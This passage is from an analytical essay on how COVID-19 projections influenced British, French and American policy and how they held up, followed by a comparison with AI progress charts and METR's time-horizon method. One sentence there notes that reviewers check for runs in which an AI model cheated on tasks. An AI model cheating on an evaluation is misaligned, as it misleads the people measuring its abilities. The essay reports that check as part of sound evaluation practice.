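Both governments and the public responded. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), by the Chicago economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, used mobile phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses to compare places in the same commuting area but under different local rules. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal orders explained only 7 of those points. Visits began to fall before the orders took effect.

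Hamada Badr and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Association between mobility patterns and COVID-19 transmission in the USA* (2020), which used phone data from the 25 worst-affected counties. Travel there fell by 35% to 63%. In many American counties, people had begun to change their behaviour days or weeks before a stay-at-home order.

In Britain the legal order seems to have mattered more. According to Google's location data, visits to shops, restaurants and leisure venues were between a third and a half below their January and early February 2020 baseline in the last few days before 23 March, and about three-quarters below it soon after. Some of the earlier fall was also involuntary, because the government had closed pubs and restaurants on 20 March.

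Christopher Jarvis and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine surveyed 1,356 British adults between 24 and 27 March. On average they had met 2.8 people the day before, 74% fewer than the 10.8 in a survey from 2005–06. That fall is close to the 75% cut in contacts outside home, school and work that Ferguson's team had assumed. But the survey began after the lockdown, so it can't show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

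People whose decision to stay at home on 18 March is counted as "voluntary" may have been responding to Johnson or Trump, to a closed school, or to a headline about 510,000 deaths. Because Goolsbee and Syverson compared neighbouring places, their method can't measure the effect of anything that reached the whole country at once, including Report 9 and Trump's guidelines. They did find that customers stayed away more where their own county had reported more deaths. The projection of 2.2 million deaths was the same in every county, so it can't explain that difference.

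If people were already cutting their contacts, the projections changed behaviour less than they changed policy. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that Ferguson later made a similar point about Sweden, crediting voluntary distancing with lowering R from about 3 to 1.4 or 1.5.

### How the models got the credit

People have believed that Imperial's model changed British policy since the change itself. In March 2020 AFP reported that the study had "forced the British government to switch up its tactics" (Medical Xpress, 2020). Opponents of lockdowns came to agree. In June the epidemiologist Laurent Toubiana told AFP that the prediction of 500,000 deaths had "forced governments' hands" and was an example of unserious science (Medical Xpress). Both admirers and critics of the modellers have a reason to present the model as influential.

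Academic papers often assume that Report 9 influenced policy. *COVID-19 Modeling Outcome versus Reality in Sweden* says that the report's projection "led to" a shift in strategy and eventually to lockdown in Britain and many other countries. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* calls the work of Imperial and IHME "particularly influential". It also criticises that work for "incredible certitude", because the best policy in a model is the best in reality only if the model is accurate and measures everything that matters.

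Engelmann and colleagues looked for the source of this belief in eight British newspapers from January to March 2020, analysing 111 articles that covered modelling in some depth. In February the newspapers printed enormous figures with little sign of alarm. On 15 February The Times mentioned a worst case of hundreds of thousands of deaths, and two days later it reported that up to 33 million people might be infected. In early March most of the newspapers accepted the government's argument that models showed it should wait for the right moment.

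After Johnson's press conference on 12 March, with other countries closing schools and pictures from Italian hospitals circulating widely, journalists began to ask why Britain was different. They became suspicious of the modelling as well as the policy, and printed demands that the government publish the modelling.

On 16 March Johnson announced the new measures without mentioning Imperial. A second group of journalists watched the announcement on a screen at the Science Media Centre, where Ferguson and his colleague Azra Ghani then presented Report 9 to them. Over the next few days nearly every paper attributed the change in policy to Imperial. Only The Guardian noted that the London School had produced similar results. The papers no longer mentioned that the same modellers had supported the previous policy. Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, rejected the idea that new evidence had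 changed the advice, and wrote that the science had "been the same since January".

Engelmann and colleagues conclude that the models gained authority because much of the press already wanted Britain to follow Italy, and the models now supported that. This explains very well why Imperial got so much credit, and why nobody had reacted to similar numbers a month earlier. It explains the decision itself less convincingly, because newspaper coverage isn't evidence of what persuaded ministers in private. Riley also circulated his argument for suppression on 10 March, three days before most of the criticism began, so the modellers were not simply following the press.

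Engelmann and colleagues discuss two earlier studies of how government used evidence. Evans read SAGE's papers and argued that ministers and scientists set too high a standard for usable evidence, which delayed action until the models were more certain than a precaution required. Rhodes and Lancaster interviewed modellers and concluded that a model becomes "evidence enough" through the people who use it and the urgency they feel, as well as through its data. Engelmann and colleagues object that both studies treat lockdown as the natural outcome without examining why action took that form.

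Attempts to measure influence directly have not settled the question. *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface* (McCabe and Donnelly, 2021) surveyed people who had attended SAGE, SPI-M and similar groups. Of the 46 who replied, 41% said they had minimal involvement in policy decisions and 15% called their involvement highly influential. About a quarter of those invited replied, and advisers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their influence. More usefully, 85% said discussions with decision-makers at least sometimes shaped the scenarios they modelled. Influence therefore ran in both directions, and a projection could reflect what ministers were already willing to consider.

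Imperial's team counted 1,746 references to its own work in policy documents from 41 countries (van Elsland, O’Hare and colleagues, 2024, *Policy impact of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team*). The average reference came 256 days after publication, so the count is very weak evidence about decisions that governments made within a week. A citation also can't show whether an official would have decided differently without the paper.

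### What would settle the question

If the projections were decisive, private records should show officials changing their minds soon after they saw new results, when little else had changed. There was no such moment in Britain, because the modelling, the first proper hospital data and the news of other countries' lockdowns all reached Downing Street within a few days. Vallance was also pressing for faster action before he had seen Report 9. Drafts of the advice from before and after each of these arrived would be more useful than further interviews, because the people involved now know which account reflects best on them.

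Some officials sought projections after they had made a choice, or picked the ones that suited it. Birx wanted a longer shutdown before she had assembled her case for it, and the Swedish agency trusted a forecast that agreed with its policy. But it is hard to see the projections as mere justification in Britain, where Ferguson's team reversed its own advice in March, or in France, where the council drew an unwelcome conclusion from a model that many French scientists distrusted.

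The evidence suggests that the projections were one of several causes. They can hardly have brought the British restrictions forward by much more than two weeks, because Whitty's estimate for London implies that, even without projections, ministers would have seen hospitals overflowing by about the start of April. Ministers also faced pressure from the press and had the example of France, so the projections more likely brought the restrictions forward by a few days. Even a few days mattered a great deal, because infections were doubling every three or four days.

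The projections probably had more influence on which measures governments chose. A minister can tell from a hospital filling up that something must be done, but not whether isolating the sick would be enough or how long the restrictions would have to last. Britain and France both learned from Imperial's results, within the same few days, whether isolating the sick would be enough.

Projections most plausibly changed decisions at the French council on 12 March, in Downing Street on the weekend of 14 March, and in the White House at the end of the month. In each case, people could already see the projected disaster happening in Lombardy or Queens. The projections showed either that the country would exceed a limit or that a specific measure would prevent a given death toll, and another government had already tried that measure or the country had already begun it. Someone the leader trusted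 presented the result when a decision was due. In February, British officials had the projected death toll, but almost none of the other conditions were in place. Nearly all of them were in place in Sweden by late March, but the people its government relied on to interpret the model did not believe the model.

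## How the projections and later charts fared, 2020 to 2026

Most later checks of Imperial's modelling tested something narrower than its critics or defenders suggest. Critics of lockdowns often treat Report 9's projection of 510,000 British deaths as a failed prediction, while Imperial's defenders treat the checks as proof that the modelling was right.

### Whether the program worked

Report 9 became famous before anyone outside Imperial could run the program behind it. On 22 March 2020 Ferguson said on Twitter that he had written thousands of lines of undocumented code more than 13 years earlier to model influenza. His team rebuilt the program with engineers from Microsoft and GitHub and released the new version about a month later. Chawla (2020), in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, reported that software engineers called the code "horrible"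 and "a buggy mess". One complaint was that it could give different results when run twice from the same starting point.

Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher who had co-founded a code-checking service called CODECHECK, then ran the files that Imperial released in June. His output was identical to Ferguson's rerun, and most of it was within 5% of the numbers in Report 9, according to the University of Cambridge. Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and he tested the rebuilt program, not the one Imperial used in March. Another group later got the original program to reproduce Report 9's results exactly on Microsoft's cloud service, but not on a Linux machine.

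These checks rule out a bug as the source of the famous numbers, but a program can reproduce its results exactly and still be wrong. Ferguson says that outsiders rarely review the code of scientific models, even when a journal reviews the paper. SPI-M-O instead relied mainly on comparing independent models. The London School team, whose model shared no code with Imperial's, had also found that the epidemic would overwhelm hospitals even with mitigation. Imperial's delay in releasing the program hurt public confidence more than it hurt the result, because critics could not check the code themselves for over a month.

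### Running the model against the first wave

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), a team of physicists at Edinburgh, tested whether CovidSim could match the real epidemic in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. They ran it with all four of Report 9's suppression measures starting in late March and lasting three months. They adjusted the start of the epidemic so that about 15,600 simulated people had died by 9 April, most of them infected before the measures began. The simulated deaths followed the recorded ones well only when R0 was between 3.0 and 3.5. Report 9 had used 2.4 and gone no higher than 2.6.

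Rice and colleagues concluded that the model would have forecast well if Imperial had started it with an R0 of about 3.5, which implies that it would have forecast poorly with the value Imperial chose. They don't regard this as a fault in the model, because nobody had the right inputs in early March. A model can also match the death curve while getting the number of infections wrong. In their best fit, about 10% of simulated people caught the virus in the first wave, while the estimate from antibody tests by June was about 5%. They thought the many deaths in care homes might explain the gap.

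The paper attracted more attention for its result on schools. Report 9's tables had already shown that adding school closures to the best mitigation package would increase total deaths, and Rice and colleagues explained why. Closing schools keeps the virus away from young people, who rarely die of it, so they remain susceptible. When the measures end, the virus spreads quickly among them and reaches older people, who have just stopped distancing.

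In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, two SPI-M members objected to how people might use this result. Matt Keeling of the University of Warwick pointed out that every simulation dropped the measures after three months and then let a second wave run with no controls. Woolhouse called the scenario "probably unrealistic", since by October 2020 the government was already bringing measures back. But he thought it illustrated the real problem that a lockdown ends an immediate crisis without providing a way out of the next one.

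Imperial presented the same paper as a vindication, in an announcement headed *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*. Rice and colleagues had confirmed what the model implies under its assumptions, but had also found that one of the most important assumptions was wrong.

### Which results were fragile

CovidSim has 940 input settings, many of which have no role in simulating COVID-19. Computer scientists in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland, with advice from Imperial's team, examined 60 of them and then concentrated on the 19 that affected the results most. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios from Report 9, both of which used all four suppression measures.

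In the first scenario, R0 was 2.4 and distancing began when new intensive care cases reached 60 a week. Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths over two years for this scenario. The new runs averaged almost double that, and their upper tail reached five or six times Report 9's figure. Relative to their averages, the results varied about three times as much as the inputs. In the second scenario, with an R0 of 2.6 and a threshold of 400 cases a week, the results varied twice as much as the inputs.

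Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second: how long people take to become infectious, how far distancing reduces contacts in the community, and how quickly people with symptoms isolate. In March, the team had made informed guesses for the two that concern behaviour. The researchers held R0 and the thresholds fixed, so the full uncertainty was wider than the variation they measured.

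Suppression projections are sensitive to small errors because the measures bring R close to 1. With an R0 of 2.4, a 55% cut in transmission leaves R at 1.08 and infections keep rising, while a 62% cut leaves it at 0.91 and they fall. A small error in the assumptions about behaviour can therefore change the projection from a shrinking epidemic to a growing one. The projection for no action is much steadier, because most people catch the virus even if R0 is slightly different. In the SIR model, raising R0 from 2.4 to 2.6 lifts the share infected only from 88% to 90%. Report 9's suppression projections were therefore its least reliable, and its projection for no action was one of the more reliable.

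### Deaths that nobody can count

Nobody can compare the projections of 510,000 and 2.2 million deaths with actual deaths, because they describe a country where people carry on as normal while the hospitals overflow, and no such country existed in 2020. The British death toll from COVID-19 eventually reached 230,000, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, but over several years and with lockdowns, better treatment and vaccines.

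Many people would have stayed at home without an order, so subtracting the deaths that occurred from the projected 510,000 does not give the number of lives the lockdown saved. This subtraction is a popular argument in favour of the projections, and Trump judged his own performance in the same way when he compared the expected American toll with 2.2 million.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the projection of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, or 0.8% of the population, was plausible. The Italian province of Bergamo, with about 1.1 million people, had roughly 6,000 more deaths than usual in the spring of 2020, or more than 0.5% of its population, even though Italy locked down.

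Some of Report 9's inputs and its suppression results can be compared with what happened.

| | Report 9 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4, with a range of 2.0 to 2.6 | 3.0 to 3.5 fits best |
| Infection fatality ratio | 0.9% | About 1% in the first wave |
| Hospital patients needing critical care | 30% | 17% in a study of 20,000 British patients |
| Peak intensive care beds with all four measures | 1,200 to 4,900 | About 3,300 patients on ventilators in April 2020 |
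| Deaths over two years with all four measures | 8,700 to 39,000 | About 48,000 in England alone by 1 July 2020 |

The fatality ratio was a very good estimate for mid-March. The critical care share was much too high, partly because doctors did not move many frail patients to intensive care. With a share of 17% instead of 30%, the best mitigation policy would have needed about 34,000 beds at its peak, not 60,000. Even 34,000 is nearly seven times as many as Britain had, so the case against mitigation still holds.

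At least two errors offset each other in Imperial's projection of the peak in intensive care, which helped make it look successful. The epidemic grew faster than Imperial had assumed, which raised demand, and fewer patients went into intensive care than it had assumed, which lowered demand. The government also went further than the four measures by closing shops and ordering people to stay at home.

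The projected deaths were far too low, only partly because of the model. Britain acted late by Report 9's standards. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care rose by 280 between 16 and 21 March, or about 390 a week, close to the highest threshold Report 9 tested for starting suppression, 400 new cases a week. The projection also assumed that the government would bring distancing back as soon as admissions passed the threshold again, which ministers did not do that autumn. Still, anyone who took 39,000 as the maximum number of deaths under suppression was badly misled.

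### IHME's forecasts

IHME had predicted what would happen, so its work is much easier to judge. On 8 April it forecast about 60,000 American deaths by 4 August, with a range of 31,000 to 127,000. The country passed 60,000 deaths on 29 April. By 4 August it had recorded more than 150,000, well above the top of the range.

The model's short-term forecasts were poor too. Statisticians led by Roman Marchant compared its early forecasts for each state with the deaths reported the next day. If its 95% ranges had been accurate, about 5% of results would have fallen outside them, but on some days around 70% did. Later versions' ranges included more of the results, mainly because IHME had widened them.

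Much of the error came from the symmetrical bell curve, which assumed that deaths would fall as fast as they had risen. Daily deaths in the United States took about six weeks to halve after the April peak. In early May, IHME added a model of transmission, and its forecast of total US deaths by 4 August rose from about 74,000 to 134,000.

IHME's forecast was less accurate than people had hoped, but it was easier to correct because anyone could see within three weeks that it was wrong. Report 9's two most quoted numbers can never be tested this way, so nobody can prove them wrong or earn much trust by having produced them.

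### Certainty, costs and behaviour

Other critics objected more to what the modellers had left out than to particular numbers. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski argued that Imperial's team had no basis for recommending suppression because it had looked only at health care. He attributed the narrow focus to training, since most epidemic modellers come from medicine and public health and regard the economy as outside their field.

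He also thought that modellers of all kinds conveyed far more certainty than they had. He and a colleague used the available data, without strong assumptions, to calculate that by 24 April 2020 the share of people in Illinois who had been infected could have been anywhere between 0.4% and 52.5%, and the infection fatality ratio anywhere between zero and 3.3%.

Manski's alternative was to spread the risk. A government would randomly assign different policies to different places, compare the results, and gradually extend the policies that worked. This is a sensible way to reopen a country, but it would have been dangerous in mid-March. A measure's effects took two to three weeks to appear, and an epidemic that doubles every five days grows about 18-fold in three weeks. Places assigned a weak policy would have had many more infections before the government could tell that the policy was too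 weak.

His complaint about certainty is strongest for the suppression results, which varied widely in the later tests. It is weaker against the conclusion that mitigation would fail, which holds across Imperial's whole range for the fatality ratio. His complaint about costs is harder to answer. Ferguson argues that scientists have no more democratic right to settle policy than other citizens, which is a good reason for modellers not to weigh lives against livelihoods themselves. But somebody else in government then had to weigh them, and SPI-M-O's remit excluded economics. Imperial's group later built models that combined the epidemic with the economy, though Ferguson says this work focused largely on other countries.

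Pawson made the related criticism that modelling had limited the government's options. He pointed out that both curves on an epidemic chart are hypothetical, and that modellers produce the lower one by changing the settings used for the upper one, so the chart does not compare inaction with real action. In practice, hospitals, schools, police forces and families all alter a policy as they carry it out. He expected lifting restrictions to be much harder than imposing them, because reopening a school with staggered entry and screening is more complicated than telling people to stay at home.

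Ferguson largely accepts the description. He says that models usually treat behaviour as constant unless a measure changes it, and that few try to predict people's reactions because nobody understands them well enough to put numbers on them. He argues that adding guesses about behaviour would make a model more complicated but no more accurate. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it supports Pawson's main recommendation that ministers should also draw on other kinds of evidence. Progress has been slow. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that modellers, doctors and behavioural experts were still working too separately during the 2022 mpox outbreak.

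### The slides of 31 October 2020

On 21 September 2020, SAGE proposed a short lockdown to interrupt the second wave, but Johnson chose regional restrictions. On 31 October he announced a four-week lockdown for England, and Whitty and Vallance presented the evidence on slides.

One slide showed how many people might die each day over the winter if nothing changed, with a curve from each of several modelling groups. The highest, from Public Health England and Cambridge, peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day in December. The country had recorded about 1,000 a day at the worst point in April. The curves were labelled as scenarios, but newspapers had already reported the 4,000 figure as the toll that ministers were trying to prevent.

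The Cambridge group's curve was about three weeks old and already wrong. It projected roughly 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the actual number was between 200 and 300. Carl Heneghan, who directs the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford, pointed this out within a day or so, and the Cambridge group had since produced lower estimates itself. Anyone could have seen the error without expertise by comparing the chart's figure for the current date with the actual number of deaths.

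A second slide, which projected hospital admissions and deaths six weeks ahead, contained a plain error. The top of its range was 1,500 deaths a day by early December, which the government corrected to 1,000 a few days later. It also cut the top of the range for admissions from 9,000 a day to 6,000. These corrections lowered the worst case from about 50% worse than April to about as bad as April.

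On 5 November, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official figures in Britain, criticised the government because ministers and advisers were quoting data publicly before releasing the sources and assumptions. It warned that this could confuse people and undermine confidence. Vallance told a parliamentary committee that he would regret it if the slides had frightened people. He and Whitty preferred the six-week projections, which fits Ferguson's view that epidemic forecasts are rarely useful more than a few weeks ahead.

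The slides do not seem to have reduced support for the policy much at first. The House of Commons approved the lockdown by 516 votes to 38, and polls found that most people were in favour. The damage was among politicians. Theresa May, Johnson's predecessor, told the Commons that the 4,000 figure was already wrong when the government used it, and that it looked as though ministers picked figures to suit their policy. Within days, dozens of Conservative MPs formed a group that demanded a cost-benefit analysis before any new restrictions, as Manski had, and an end to what they saw as the government scientists' monopoly on advice.

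The case for acting did not depend on the slide. Admissions were rising, and in January 2021, after a more infectious variant had spread, Britain recorded more than 1,200 deaths a day despite further restrictions. But the government showed a curve that was three weeks old and already wrong, which made it easy to criticise. An up-to-date chart of hospital patients would have been less dramatic but much harder to attack.

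### The Omicron scenarios

The Omicron variant reached Britain in late November 2021, and cases were soon doubling every two to three days. On 8 December the government brought in its "Plan B" of face masks, home working and COVID passes for large venues. Three days later the London School published scenarios for England with no stricter measures, which ranged from about 25,000 to 75,000 deaths by the end of April. On 18 December SPI-M-O summarised the work of several groups, which suggested that hospital admissions might peak at 3,000 to 10,000 a day and deaths at 600 to 6,000 a day.

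This time ministers in England declined to go further. The cabinet met on 20 December and postponed a decision, and a week later the government confirmed there would be no new restrictions before the new year. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all tightened their rules after Christmas. Johnson would have struggled to do the same, because about 100 Conservative MPs had voted against COVID passes on 14 December.

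Admissions in England peaked at a little over 2,000 a day and deaths at fewer than 300, both below the bottom of SPI-M-O's ranges. The main reason was that the scenarios generally treated Omicron as about as severe as Delta, the previous variant, although doctors in South Africa were already reporting milder illness. On 23 December the UK Health Security Agency estimated that people with Omicron were 50% to 70% less likely to need admission to hospital. Reducing SPI-M-O's range for admissions by that much gives 900 to 5,000 a day, which includes the actual peak. People had also become more cautious before Christmas, and millions had just had a booster vaccine.

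Fraser Nelson, the editor of The Spectator, asked Medley on Twitter why the modellers had not included a milder variant. Medley replied that they generally modelled what policy teams asked for, and that decision-makers were mostly interested in situations that required a decision. If officials ask only about outcomes that would call for restrictions, the published scenarios will lean towards bad outcomes, even if every group's calculations are correct. A reader who sees ten alarming curves will naturally assume that a mild winter is unlikely.

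Critics took the episode as proof that ministers had been right to ignore the modellers. The decision worked out well, but on 20 December the cabinet did not yet have British estimates of severity, and cases were doubling so quickly that waiting a week was a serious risk. Ministers were relying on early reports from South Africa, boosters and their own political judgement. They had also learned to discount scenarios, partly because of the October slides. Doing so helped them with Omicron but would have been disastrous in March 2020, when officials had also hoped that the worst case would turn out to be milder.

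The inquiry later concluded that ministers had not understood the difference between forecasts and scenarios. The modellers usually labelled them correctly, but a label does little to stop viewers from reading a scenario as a forecast when they see a single steep curve at a press conference about new restrictions.

### The 23,000 deaths

The inquiry itself made a similar mistake in the executive summary of its November 2025 report, where it wrote that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Hallett was more careful when she presented the report, saying that "the evidence suggests" this. The main text gave the figure as an estimate of what could have happened.

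In a 2021 paper in Science Translational Medicine, Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London fitted a model to data on hospital patients, deaths and antibodies in each region of England. They estimated that a lockdown one week earlier could have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. The earlier lockdown could therefore have avoided between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

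Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, told the inquiry in a letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that "established" overstated the confidence in the figure and could mislead the public. He also objected that the inquiry had presented the figure as the effect of an earlier stay-at-home order alone. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model imposed both the compulsory lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The figure therefore assumes that Johnson advised people to avoid pubs on 9 March and ordered them to stay at home on 16 March.

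The difference could be large. Suppose that the voluntary advice held infections level for a week, and that a lockdown would have halved them every two weeks. A lockdown on 16 March would then have meant about 29% fewer infections from 23 March onwards, though it could not have saved anyone already infected. If infections were still growing under the voluntary advice, the gain would have been greater. Knock and colleagues found that only the national lockdown consistently brought R below 1, but Vallance thinks the voluntary measures may already have done so.

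Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word "established" was too definitive and promised stricter checks on statistics in future summaries. He did not withdraw the estimate. He wrote that the paper had not made clear that it included the voluntary measures, and that Hallett's finding rested on all the evidence she had heard, not on one model.

Heneghan and his Oxford colleague Tom Jefferson thought there was a more basic problem than the wording. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports their argument that the inquiry had turned a "what if" into a historical fact. They wrote that the model depends on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading and how people would have responded to earlier restrictions. They also objected that it mixed voluntary and legal measures and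 was not a peer-reviewed journal study.

The paper did appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so the last point is mistaken. They are also wrong to class the paper with the scenarios of 2020. Ferguson distinguishes prospective modelling, which has to assume what will happen, from retrospective modelling, which fits a model to what happened. By 2021 Knock and colleagues knew how the first wave had grown and declined, so they did not have to guess how fast the virus was spreading in early March.

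The modellers had to assume that people would have responded in the same way a week earlier, and Heneghan and Jefferson have a good point about this. Britain had recorded only a handful of deaths by 9 March, so people might well have ignored advice to avoid pubs and restaurants. Danes, however, accepted school closures on 11 March, when Denmark had reported no deaths. Nobody can test this assumption, and the model's 95% range does not include the uncertainty about it.

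Simple arithmetic still supports the estimate. If infections were doubling every three to five days, introducing every measure a week earlier would have made the first wave 62% to 80% smaller, provided people responded in the same way. The model's 48% reduction implies that infections were not quite doubling each week, which is slower growth than any estimate SAGE was using at the time. On this evidence, 23,000 is a cautious estimate for introducing every measure a week earlier, but probably too high for bringing forward only the legal order.

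Others reject the idea entirely. UnHerd (2025) called it "simply not credible" and cited a review of many studies that found lockdowns had reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. That review mainly compared compulsory restrictions with voluntary ones, so it gives fair reason to doubt how much the legal order achieved by itself. It does not measure the harm of doing nothing for another week while infections double. The 23,000 figure also covers only deaths up to 1 July 2020. A smaller first wave would have left slightly more people susceptible in the second, so some of those deaths might have happened later.

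The UK Government (2026) responded to the inquiry's recommendations on 25 March 2026 and broadly agreed with them. On scientific advice, it said that it already keeps a register of experts for SAGE and would improve how it chooses them during 2026. Hallett had recommended recruiting through regular open calls, which the government described as a longer-term ambition. It also promised to review support for SAGE members, including when to compensate universities for the members' time.

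The government's answer on publication matters most for charts. It did not begin publishing SAGE's advice routinely until 29 May 2020, more than two months after the first lockdown. Hallett recommended that in future emergencies the government publish technical advice and minutes at the earliest opportunity, unless it had a good reason not to, such as national security. The government agreed that transparency was important and said it would try to publish as soon as practicable, but added that releasing advice could sometimes have harmful effects. Its guidance still says that SAGE's papers will appear "as and when appropriate", so ministers could still show the public a steep curve and publish the assumptions behind it the following week.

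## AI trend charts compared with the projections of March 2020

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2025 that people were misjudging AI as they had misjudged COVID-19. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes his complaint that the pandemic's timing and scale were "obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends" long before politicians and journalists took it seriously. Schrittwieser extrapolated a chart of AI progress and predicted that by mid-2026 models would complete tasks that take a person a full working day. Models reached that level a few months earlier than he predicted.

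His account of 2020 is only half right, because the trend alone could not show how large the epidemic would become. If an epidemic started with 1,000 infections a day and kept doubling every five days, it would be infecting 66 million people a day after 80 days, which is about the whole population of Britain. Advisers could estimate the scale because they had a theory of why epidemics stop. They could estimate the timing from the trend alone, but their estimate was wrong by several days.

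Matt Shumer took the comparison to a much larger audience with an essay in February 2026. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón reports that people had read it more than 70 million times and objects that its evidence is almost all personal, such as Shumer's account of telling an AI what to build, walking away and coming back to finished work.

Most critics accepted that AI was improving quickly but attacked the comparison with a virus. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, agreed with the essay about AI's record speeds on complex tasks but called its other conclusions irresponsible. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, called the analogy "fundamentally wrong". John Coogan, a host of the technology show TBPN, replied with an editorial titled *AI Is Not Covid*. According to TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026),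 the show's hosts argued that AI would affect one industry after another, whereas the virus threatened everyone at once. They also cited a month in which American employers added over 130,000 jobs when forecasters had expected 65,000. Pavón argues that, unlike COVID-19, AI has to get through human institutions such as markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules.

This is a good objection to predictions of sudden mass unemployment. It is much weaker against predictions of misuse, because a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers can use a new model without going through a procurement process. The jobs figure also lags behind events, as the death counts did in early March 2020, because it reflects what employers had already done with older models.

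Other critics doubt the extrapolation itself. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that a baby that doubles its weight in four months won't weigh a trillion pounds when it leaves for college. COVID-19 cases stopped doubling too. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the repeated underestimates of AI "exponential blindness", and the record so far supports that view. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who drew straight lines on graphs of AI progress, but its author added "It looks like I was wrong!" in a 2026 note.

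### How METR measures a time horizon

The graph in most of these arguments comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR begins with a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. The January 2026 version had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more, according to METR (2026).

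METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates.

The AI model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. It can be written as:

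P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Suppose h is two hours and β is 0.6. The model would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

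METR plots the time horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, though many people think it means that a model can work alone for that long. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being even on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because an employee who knows the project would often be quicker.

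### From an hour to a working week

METR published the first version in March 2025. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, the best model then had a horizon of just under an hour, and the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months. The January 2026 version put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period but 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days. The horizon grows 6.9-fold in a year at the new rate, compared with 4.6-fold at the old one.

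Forecasts went out of date quickly. In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast looked much too conservative.

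The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models were succeeding at nearly every task METR had, so the result depended on a handful of long tasks. Choices in the analysis also mattered more. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is a small difference in time, because a horizon that doubles every four months makes up a 20% cut in about six weeks. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

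It published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's January range.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They included some tasks that call for judgement, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's test at the research group Epoch AI gave a similar result, with none of six models meeting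 the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more far-reaching criticism, using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam extended METR's trend to September 2026 using another index and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon inside Google (about 9 minutes).

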